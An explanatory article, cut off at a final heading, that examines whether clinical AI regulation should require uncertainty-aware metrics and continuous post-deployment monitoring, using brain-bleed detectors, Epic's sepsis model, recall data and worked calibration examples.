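# Should regulation of clinical AI require uncertainty metrics and continuous monitoring after deployment?

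## What is being proposed, and why?

Clinical AI is software that informs or makes decisions about individual patients. It is built with machine learning, in which a program works out the rules for a decision from thousands of past examples instead of developers writing them. Hospitals use it for tasks such as reading scans, estimating which patients are likely to deteriorate and measuring tumours. Where the law treats it as a medical device, it is called an AI-enabled medical device and needs authorisation or certification before sale. Some researchers want regulators to also require a report of how uncertain its outputs are, and continuous checks, task by task, for as long as hospitals use it.

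### A brain-bleed detector, from training to daily use

Bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage) is an emergency, and a CT scan of the head normally shows it. But a scan can wait in a queue before a radiologist opens it. Several companies therefore sell software that examines head scans as they arrive and alerts the radiologist to suspected bleeds. One is Scaida BrainCT-ICH, from the Canadian company mlHealth 360. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared it in November 2025.

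Developing a product like this starts with old scans. For Annalise Enterprise, a device of the same legal class for detecting strokes caused by blocked arteries, radiologists labelled more than 200,000 brain scans, and the developer trained a neural network on them (FDA, 2026). For the final test, two specialists judged each scan, with a third to break ties, and the developer compared the network's answers with their judgements. An answer that testers accept as true, such as the specialists' judgements here, is called a reference label.

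To get authorisation by the American route that Scaida took, a company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. mlHealth 360 ran Scaida on 294 stored scans from three US institutions and compared the results with the judgments of three neuroradiologists, according to the FDA (2025) clearance file. The company ran no clinical tests, so the evidence for clearance did not cover how radiologists work with the tool.

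Scaida takes about six seconds per scan in a hospital, according to company figures in Hall (2025), and returns one of two results, suspected bleed or no suspected bleed. It does not give the type of bleed or a degree of confidence. A radiologist still reads every scan, as with all tools in this class under FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The agency also listed ways these tools can still harm patients. A bleed that the software misses is not moved up the queue, and a false alarm can move other patients' scans down it.

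### How to count right and wrong answers

The percentages in Scaida's clearance file imply these counts:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 163 | 12 | 175 |
| Software does not flag it | 25 | 94 | 119 |
| Total | 188 | 106 | 294 |

Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the software flags, here 163 of 188 (86.7%). Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it does not flag, here 94 of 106 (88.7%). Prevalence is the share of all scans that show a bleed, here 188 of 294 (63.9%).

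A model of this kind gives each scan a score, and the software flags scans that score above a threshold the developer picks. With a lower threshold, the software catches more bleeds but also raises more false alarms. AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Scaida's AUC was 0.926.

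A prevalence of 63.9% is far higher than hospitals see. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* described an emergency department where about 14% of patients who had a head CT had a bleed. At Emory University the figure was 6.5%. If Scaida kept its test accuracy on 1,000 scans at Emory's prevalence, it would flag 56 of the 65 bleeds and 106 of the 935 scans without one. About two in three alarms would be false, compared with 12 of 175 in the test, even though the software was the same. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had another cleared bleed detector at work, and only 18.5% found its false alarms rare enough to be acceptable.

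Accuracy can also differ between testing and clinical use. The cause most often suspected is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers built a model and the data it meets in use. The Emory figures come from *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a year of scans that a commercial bleed detector had processed. On 48,208 scans, the detector's sensitivity was 81.5%, compared with 93.6% at FDA clearance, and it missed about 580 of 3,136 bleeds. Its specificity was 97.4%, up from 92.3% at clearance. A stricter threshold for flagging bleeds would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

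The size of that gap is uncertain. Chavoshi and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the reference labels from radiologists' written reports, and in their own check its specificity was 97%. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled even 1% of the bleed-free reports as showing a bleed, and the detector correctly left those scans unflagged, the labelling errors would be enough to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Still, lower sensitivity in practice is consistent with the wider literature. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies and found sensitivity 7–8% lower in real use than on benchmark data. A product's performance in a hospital can differ from the figure on its label from the first day of use, so these gaps don't show that the products got worse over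 time.

### The proposal

The proposal that medical models should report their uncertainty predates the call for regulation to require it. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued in *Second opinion needed* that models should communicate the uncertainty of individual predictions and abstain when it is high. In a *Nature Medicine* comment piece publicised by the University of Southampton (2023), Ben MacArthur and colleagues similarly complained that developers pursue average accuracy and neglect to quantify and communicate the uncertainty of each decision.

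Supporters of regulation cite a 2023 paper by Chua, Kim and colleagues in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare* argues that users need to know both a model's general accuracy and its confidence in each prediction, and that existing systems often leave out the second. The paper aims to prevent what Massachusetts General Hospital's *Research Spotlight* (2023), a summary from the lead researchers' own hospital, calls "unsafe prediction failure", in which the model gets a case wrong and either gives no sign of doubt or signals high confidence. The summary compares a good system to a junior doctor who asks a senior colleague when unsure. This is called deferral, and it means the model withholds its answer on an uncertain case and passes the case to a clinician.

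Chua and colleagues separate applications that can tolerate some errors from those that can tolerate none. The brain-bleed flag is in the first group because a radiologist reads every scan anyway, while software that signed off normal scans with no human reader would be in the second. For the second group, they want developers to build "zero error" systems, which defer any case they might get wrong. A model could reach zero errors by deferring every case, so its error rate means little without the share of cases it defers.

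All this is advice to the people who build and use the systems; neither regulators nor monitoring appear in the paper's abstract. Later work on uncertainty in healthcare cites it for a stronger demand, which has two parts:

1. Regulators should require uncertainty-aware metrics, meaning measures of how far users can rely on a model's stated confidence, as distinct from how often its answers are right. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequency, is one. Coverage is another: it applies to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate.
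2. Regulators should require continuous, task-specific monitoring after deployment, meaning repeated measurement of a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy while it is in clinical use.

Stanford HAI's policy brief on brain-bleed detectors, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), takes nearly the same position. It recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to set up post-deployment monitoring, and it offers a tool that estimates confidence for each scan. The brief comes from the team that developed the tool, so it is not a neutral source on the tool's usefulness.

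### Average accuracy, one patient, and change over time

People use "uncertainty" for several different problems, and the proposal does not treat them all.

The FDA file gives a 95% confidence interval of 81.1% to 90.8% for Scaida's 86.7% sensitivity. The interval reflects chance in which cases were sampled. Another 188 bleeds from the same hospitals would have produced a somewhat different figure, and a larger test would narrow the range. US labelling rules for triage software already call for this kind of statistic. Monitoring would also narrow the interval by adding cases, but neither part of the proposal is mainly about this kind of uncertainty. The interval also doesn't account for how other hospitals may differ from the three in the test.

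A radiologist reading a scan wants to know whether the software is right about that patient, which an average can't show. At Emory, the detector caught 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 mm and 75.2% of small ones, so the absence of a flag was much weaker evidence against a small bleed than against a large one. Uncertainty-aware metrics are meant to help with this. The model attaches a confidence level to each result, and the metric tests, over many patients, whether those confidence levels are reliable.

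The software's accuracy may also decline over time, even if its code has not changed, because a hospital replaces its scanners or starts to receive different patients. Monitoring is the part of the proposal that addresses this performance drift. Confidence scores alone are not enough, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong results on unfamiliar scans. However, a growing share of low-confidence results may alert a hospital to a problem before any reference labels arrive.

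A product could meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. Monitoring might show that a detector's sensitivity stays at 90% for years without showing which patients with the condition are among the 10% it misses.

### What "task-specific" means

The review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* describes several uses of AI for brain bleeds alone: detecting the bleed, outlining it to measure its volume, and predicting whether it will grow. US law makes comparable distinctions. The list of radiology devices on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations, has separate entries for triage software, detection and diagnosis software, and quantitative imaging software.

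Triage tools are meant to save time, so monitoring has to measure time as well as missed bleeds. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* covered a comparison on 9,954 head scans. Reports on scans with a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it, which measuring sensitivity alone would not have shown. Alhasan and colleagues, however, found that the time to notify staff of a critical case fell from 75 to 32 minutes with AI. The two studies timed slightly different things, but the contrast suggests that the benefit depends on how a hospital works, which is a reason to measure it at each hospital.

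Risk scores can be wrong in a different way. Suppose a model that predicts which bleeds will grow ranks patients well but reports twice the true risk, so a patient with a 20% risk gets a score of 40%. The doubling doesn't change the model's AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But surgeons who act on the scores may operate on people who would have done well without surgery. A calibration check would catch the error by comparing the predicted risks with how often bleeds actually grew.

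Segmentation tools, which trace the outline of a bleed, can detect every bleed and still measure its volume incorrectly. If the software measures a 30 ml bleed as 24 ml on Monday and correctly as 30 ml on Tuesday, the bleed will appear to have grown by 25% when it hasn't changed. The useful measures for these tools are the error in volume and the overlap between the software's outline and an expert's. A rule that required the same metric for every product would miss most of these failures.

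### The argument for a mandate, and the objections

Supporters of a mandate argue that buyers and clinicians cannot see how well a tool will work in their own hospital. The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports sensitivities from 68% to 100% for commercial tools that detect brain bleeds, and these tend to be lower in studies that followed patients forward than in studies of stored scans. A hospital that buys one product has little way to tell where in that range its sensitivity will fall. Even a good local accuracy figure can omit scans that the software failed to process. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of a bleed detector in the US veterans' health system. The software returned an error on 3,383 of 61,704 scans, and the accuracy analysis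 excluded those scans.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that radiology AI commonly goes unmonitored after deployment, which leaves users to tell good outputs from bad ones on their own. Of the 65 radiologists in the 2026 survey, two trusted the software when it contradicted their first impression. The survey covered one product and relied on self-report, but a detector that almost no radiologist trusts over their own first impression will rarely lead them to a bleed they missed. Del Gaizo and colleagues suggest communicating confidence more clearly as one possible remedy.

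The other half of the argument is that regulators judge a model on evidence gathered once, before sale, such as Scaida's 294 scans, while hospitals may use it for years on patients and scanners that were not in the test. Vendors could volunteer the missing information, but a vendor that publishes its product's weaknesses risks losing sales to a rival that doesn't, whereas a legal duty would require both to disclose them.

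Opponents have several replies:

- Monitoring accuracy takes reference labels, and someone has to pay the specialists who supply them.
- Most methods for estimating a model's confidence need access to its inner workings, which vendors of closed commercial products do not give.
- Confidence scores may mislead most on unfamiliar patients, where clinicians need them most.
- Busy clinicians may ignore an extra number on the screen, or trust it too much.
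- Regulators already place safety duties on manufacturers after sale, so a new rule might duplicate them.
- Heavier rules could keep useful tools from patients, a concern the FDA itself raised in 2020 when it justified a lighter class for triage software by better access to "beneficial innovative devices".

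## Does clinical AI get worse after it is deployed?

Some clinical AI does get worse after deployment, but nobody knows how common this is. A 2026 study found that several deployed models lost accuracy over time, while another from the same year followed a model that held steady. The best-known failure in the field, a sepsis alert from the software company Epic, did badly in the earliest data that outside researchers checked, so as far as anyone can tell, the problem was not a decline.

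### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts distribution shifts into covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. If x is what the model receives about a patient, such as a scan or blood results, and y is the true answer, then p(x) is how common each kind of input is, p(y) is how common each answer is, and p(y|x) is how often an answer is true among patients with a given input.

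In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. For example, a hospital might start to serve an older population. A given set of blood results still indicates the same risk of disease, but the model is now used on more patients of a kind that was rare in its training data. Accuracy falls if the model performs poorly on those patients, but changes little if it performs well on them.

Label shift occurs when a condition becomes more or less common but the people who have it look the same as before, as happens with flu every winter. The model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but its predicted risks become inaccurate. Suppose a pattern of symptoms is four times as common in patients with flu as in patients without it. When 5% of patients have flu, a patient with that pattern has a 17% chance of having flu. When 10% have flu, the chance is 31%, but a model developed when the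 rate was 5% will still report 17%.

In concept drift, the probability of an outcome given the inputs, p(y|x), changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Suppose a hospital adopts a drug that stops many brain bleeds from growing. Scans taken on arrival look the same as before, but fewer bleeds go on to grow, so a model that predicts growth now overstates the risk.

Concept drift is the kind that can harm accuracy without visibly changing the inputs. A hospital that compared this month's scans with last year's would find nothing wrong, and would learn of the problem only from patient outcomes. Label shift usually shows up in the inputs, since more flu means more fevers. In practice, the three kinds of drift tend to occur together. The review *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* lists new laboratory instruments as a cause of shifted inputs and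 updated treatment guidelines as a cause of concept drift, and a hospital could easily introduce both in the same month.

### A sepsis alert that did badly from the start

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic sells electronic health records to a large share of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that recalculates each hospital patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

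*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, about one in eight of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

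The gap came mainly from different definitions of sepsis and had little to do with the passage of time. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by predicting what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

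External validations of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's other prediction tools also had highly variable AUCs in real-world studies, and that these were lower than the company's own figures.

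In failed transfer, a model does well on its developer's data but poorly at a new site from the first day. Research models that no hospital has used can show it too, so deterioration after deployment can't be the explanation. In *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026) trained six skin-lesion classifiers on one public image collection and tested them on 15,172 images from a hospital in Barcelona. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers for each diagnosis, fell by 25 percentage points.

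A hospital can test whether a model developed elsewhere works on its own patients before it affects anyone, by running it for a few months with the scores hidden from clinicians and comparing the scores with outcomes. Continuous monitoring would find the same fault, but only after clinicians had started receiving alerts. So the Epic case, which advocates of oversight cite more than any other, mainly supports local testing before use.

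### What happened during COVID-19

The pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic sepsis model in four health systems. From three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the volume of alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

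Later authors treat this as a textbook case of drift. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a paper about how accuracy gaps between patient groups can change after deployment, says the pandemic disrupted the model's performance, but the counts don't establish that. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a model that was working well would have flagged more of them. The 2021 count did not measure accuracy, as its authors acknowledged. They also pointed out that even correct alerts could be a poor fit, because hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis and the new patients had a virus.

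The episode does support tracking the share of patients with an alert, which takes little effort. A doubling in that share is visible the same week, without reference labels, and it was reason enough for someone to investigate.

### The sepsis model since then

Michigan went back to the original model after the pause and used it until late 2024. Epic had released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) assessed the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting directly after each had switched to it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The original version, still running unseen in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse at every site.

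The second version still performs differently across health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alert threshold at 14 on the 100-point scale and another at 37. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

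### Models that researchers followed over time

Showing that a model has declined requires measuring it at the same place more than once. The most detailed recent attempt is Georgy Kopanitsa's *Validation is not enough* (2026), which tracked four models in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time. Each model made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

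The table gives AUC and calibration slope. The slope compares the spread of the predicted risks with the spread of the real ones, on a logarithmic scale, and is 1 when they match. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so high risks are overestimated and low risks are underestimated.

| What the model predicts | AUC before use | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
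|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a CT or MRI scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The intensive-care model's loss of calibration seems more serious than its modest fall in AUC from 0.82 to 0.78. Kopanitsa also reports that the model's intercept, which measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall, had moved from about zero to −0.36. If the slope and intercept describe a single fitted line, patients given an 80% risk ended up in intensive care about 65% of the time, and those given a 5% risk did so about 8% of the time. Ward teams used a risk threshold to decide whom to review, so errors like these change which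 patients are seen.

Some of each drop happened between the validation data and the first six months. That part could be because the models failed to transfer to new data or because the validation set overstated their performance. The change from the first six months to the later period is a fairer measure of decline, and it is smaller. AUC fell by 0.03 to 0.04 in three of the models and by 0.01 in the outpatient model, whose changes could be due to chance.

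Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsens before AUC does. That holds for the intensive-care and sepsis models, but the scan-based model looks more like the reverse, since its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months while its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1.

Calibration worsened most when inputs were missing or arrived late, and this worsening had almost no relation to changes in patient demographics. In the intensive-care and sepsis models, the missing data were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and record fields that staff had not yet completed. These are associations, and they come from one organisation, one author and four unnamed products that outsiders can't check. But they suggest that much of the decline came from problems detectable in the inputs, which would be easier to monitor than concept drift.

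Each of these models would have passed, or nearly passed, a local test on the day it went live. Only repeated measurement could have found the later decline, so the case for continuous monitoring depends on evidence of this kind, and there is little of it.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), however, detected no drift in the accuracy of the second version of Epic's model. The researchers ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, from March to August 2024 and calculated its accuracy week by week. By the end of the run, the model's training data were 15 months old.

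But six months is a short time, and Dutta and colleagues checked for drift in AUC and a related ranking measure, not in calibration. The intensive-care and sepsis models in Kopanitsa's study would also have looked nearly stable after six months if judged by AUC alone.

### What recalls add

Recall records cover far more products than the follow-up studies do. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device because of a fault. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with US authorisation to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors.

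Recalls of clinical AI devices are most common soon after clearance, which is easier to explain by faults present at launch than by drift. Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of recall events came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that reach the US market by the "substantially equivalent" route. Many of the devices were new, which by itself would make early recalls look more common, but the pattern remains after adjusting for this. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, a further 3.1% in the next two years together and 1.7% in the two after that. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which also suggests problems with testing before sale.

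Ren, Zheng and colleagues' *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports a lower total, 43 recalled devices out of 903. Its recall data come from an earlier study, Windecker, Baj and colleagues' *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which stops at August 2024. The totals probably differ because the higher count has a later search date and because the teams matched recalls to products differently.

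Most usefully, they separate software from hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of standalone software. An "AI-enabled device" can be an entire scanner, so its recall may concern a part unrelated to the model. Brain-bleed detectors and similar tools are standalone software, the group with the 2.1% recall rate.

That low figure is weak evidence that the software works well. A model whose sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% produces no error message, so unless someone measures the drop, the manufacturer has no grounds for a recall. If a developer repairs a model through an update that it doesn't label as a recall, Lee and colleagues don't count the repair.

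### Why the rate of decline is unknown

Few devices are measured after sale. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Researchers may also publish more often on models they already suspect of getting worse, which would make decline look more common than it is.

A model's measured performance also depends on how the condition it predicts is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on one set of patients against three accepted definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That range is wider than any decline in Kopanitsa's table. If a hospital changed its definition between two checks, the model could appear to get worse or better when it had not changed.

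Clinicians' reactions can distort the figures too. When a ward team acts on a high risk score and the patient recovers without intensive care, the prediction counts as a false alarm, so a useful model can appear to lose calibration. Reactions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the 2026 validation of Epic's second version, Wong and colleagues warned that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. The patient could then count as a sepsis case partly because of the alert. The silent run at Mass General Brigham avoided both problems because no clinician saw the scores, but clinicians have to see the scores once a hospital puts the model into use.

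US regulators collect reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a consumer glucose meter, account for 594 of the reports. In the two reports classed as deaths, the family or the manufacturer did not attribute the death to the device.

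The database developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants, where a failure happens to one patient on one day. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't fit this kind of report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that gives an 80% chance of disease to a patient who turns out to be healthy. This may not be an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated, but no report about a single patient could reveal that.

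MAUDE reports cannot be used to calculate a rate, however many there are, because MAUDE does not record how often anyone uses a device. They also cannot show a trend at a particular hospital, because all 943 reports lacked the location of the event and 32% lacked the date. Doctors may also stop looking at a tool they find useless, which generates no report. Ren and colleagues found that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched, which suggests that many problems go unrecorded.

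ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, is trying to fill part of the gap. It has run a free, confidential reporting network since 1972 and has now explicitly opened it to AI errors and near misses, including outputs that staff caught before they reached a patient. It also published a survey of 124 people, mostly hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) said an error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

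The third who were unsure may be the most informative group, since it is their job to know. Otherwise the survey is weak evidence. It is small, ECRI didn't describe in its announcement how it chose the respondents, and the tools they met most often were "ambient scribes", which draft notes from a recorded consultation, not models that diagnose or predict. The published results also don't include how often the tools were right, or whether any of them had become less accurate since the hospital started using it.

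## What are uncertainty-aware metrics, and what do they measure?

The calibration slope, which fell in all four models Kopanitsa followed, is one uncertainty-aware metric. Others apply to a list of possible answers, an interval around one patient's risk, or a rule for passing cases to a clinician. Most require only simple arithmetic. They measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

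### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose a model gives two patients the same 50% risk that their brain bleed will grow. The first resembles thousands of patients in the development data, half of whose bleeds grew. The second has a rare clotting disorder that only four patients in the data had.

The first patient's uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance. Two patients can match on everything the model receives and still have different outcomes, and more data of the same kind would not change that. The second patient's uncertainty is mostly epistemic, which *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines as a lack of knowledge about the best possible model. Data on more people with the disorder would reduce this uncertainty.

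For the first patient, the doctor can rely on the 50% and weigh the harms of treatment against an even chance of growth. A second opinion based on the same scan would add little, though a new kind of test might help. For the second patient, the doctor has reason to disregard the number and ask a specialist in clotting disorders.

A single probability cannot distinguish chance uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty. In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) moved two clusters of simulated cases closer together and tracked a point halfway between them. Chance uncertainty at that point rose and epistemic uncertainty fell, but the model's probabilities stayed equal throughout. Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart requires more information, such as how much the answer would change if developers built the model again.

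### Calibration

To draw a calibration plot, researchers sort patients with known outcomes by predicted risk and divide them into ten groups of equal size. For each group, they plot the average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the event on the vertical axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. The model underestimates risk where points lie above the diagonal and overestimates it where they lie below.

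*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, its AUC was 0.91. But the model generally underestimated the risk, which the AUC does not show. Almost the whole calibration curve lay above the diagonal, and there were 23% more cancers than the predicted risks added up to.

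Two scores reduce calibration to a single number. In both, p is a predicted risk between 0 and 1.

- The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all patients, where y is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 otherwise. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% adds 0.64 to the sum if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. Lower is better.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum over groups of (n_b/N) × |observed − predicted|. Here n_b is the number of patients in the group, N is the total number of patients, "observed" is the share of the group who had the event, and "predicted" is the group's average risk. Zero is the best result.

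In the following made-up example, 165 of 1,000 patients have the event. For each patient, model B predicts twice the risk that model A predicts.

| Patients | Had the event | Model A's risk | Model B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 (5%) | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 60 (20%) | 20% | 40% |
| 200 | 80 (40%) | 40% | 80% |

Both models rank the patients in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.75. Model A's ECE is 0. Model B's is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.165, so its predicted risks are wrong by 16.5 percentage points on average. The Brier score is 0.120 for model A and 0.165 for model B. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of zero would also score 0.165.

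If a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 30%, model A selects 200 people and model B selects 500. Of the extra 300, 240 would not have had the event.

A model can also be well calibrated and useless. If it gave every patient in the example a risk of 16.5%, its ECE would be 0, because 16.5% of them do have the event. But its AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) makes the same point about a model that reports only how common a disease is. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell patients apart, so the model that gives everyone 16.5% would score worse than model A, at 0.138 compared with 0.120.

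The Brier score depends on how common the event is, so a regulator could not set one pass mark for all products. An uninformative model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half of patients have the event, but about 0.01 when 1% have it. A scaled version partly avoids this problem by comparing a model's score with that of the uninformative model.

ECE has two weaknesses that matter more for a legal requirement. First, errors within a group can cancel out. Suppose a group contains 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% and a true risk of 20%, and another 100 with a predicted risk of 20% and a true risk of 10%. The group's average prediction is 15%, and 15% of the patients have the event, so the group's error is zero. Putting the two sets of patients in separate groups would have revealed the errors.

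The name "expected calibration error" (ECE) also covers two different calculations. Van Calster and colleagues compare predicted risk with how often the event happens. *An Explainable and Fair AI Tool for PCOS Risk Assessment* (2025), which covers a model for polycystic ovary syndrome, compares the model's confidence in its answer with how often the answer is right. Suppose half of patients have a predicted risk of 30% and a true risk of 20%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 70% and a true risk of 60%. The model overestimates everyone's risk by 10 points, so ECE by the first definition is 0.10. By the second, the model answers "no" for the first half and "yes" for the second, both with 70% confidence. It is right for 80% of the first half and 60% of the second, which averages to 70%, so its ECE is zero if both halves fall in the same group. A rule that required developers to report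 ECE without defining it would let them choose between the two calculations.

Experts also disagree about significance tests. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* recommends a calibration plot, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, or both. The test checks whether the plot's grouped points differ from the diagonal by more than chance would explain. Van Calster and colleagues call it outdated, because a model can pass in a small study for lack of data and fail in a very large one over a trivial error. Their argument is persuasive, since a model should not be able to pass by being tested on fewer patients. They recommend a calibration plot with confidence intervals.

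When a model chooses among several diagnoses, a calibration requirement would have to cover the probability of every diagnosis, not just the top one. Humpherys and Jones describe a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. The model gives a 52% probability of acid reflux or a similar complaint, 18% of muscle pain, and 30% of three dangerous causes combined. If the screen shows only the leading diagnosis, the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days appears to be 0.1%. The average risk over all five causes, weighted by their probabilities, is 5.6%. The display would be dangerous even if the leading diagnosis were perfectly calibrated, meaning it was right in exactly 52% of such patients.

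Calibration also does not measure whether a model leads to better decisions. Van Calster and colleagues recommend assessing this with a measure such as net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects wrongly. Surgeons who use ADNEX often choose more extensive surgery when the risk of cancer is at least 10%, which implies that they would accept nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer properly. The penalty for each unnecessary operation is therefore one ninth of the credit for a correct one. At that threshold, ADNEX selected 414 women with cancer and 164 without, for a net benefit of (414 − 164/9)/894 = 0.44. Extensive surgery for all 894 women would have scored 0.43, so the model was slightly useful even though it underestimated the risk of cancer.

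### Intervals around one patient's risk

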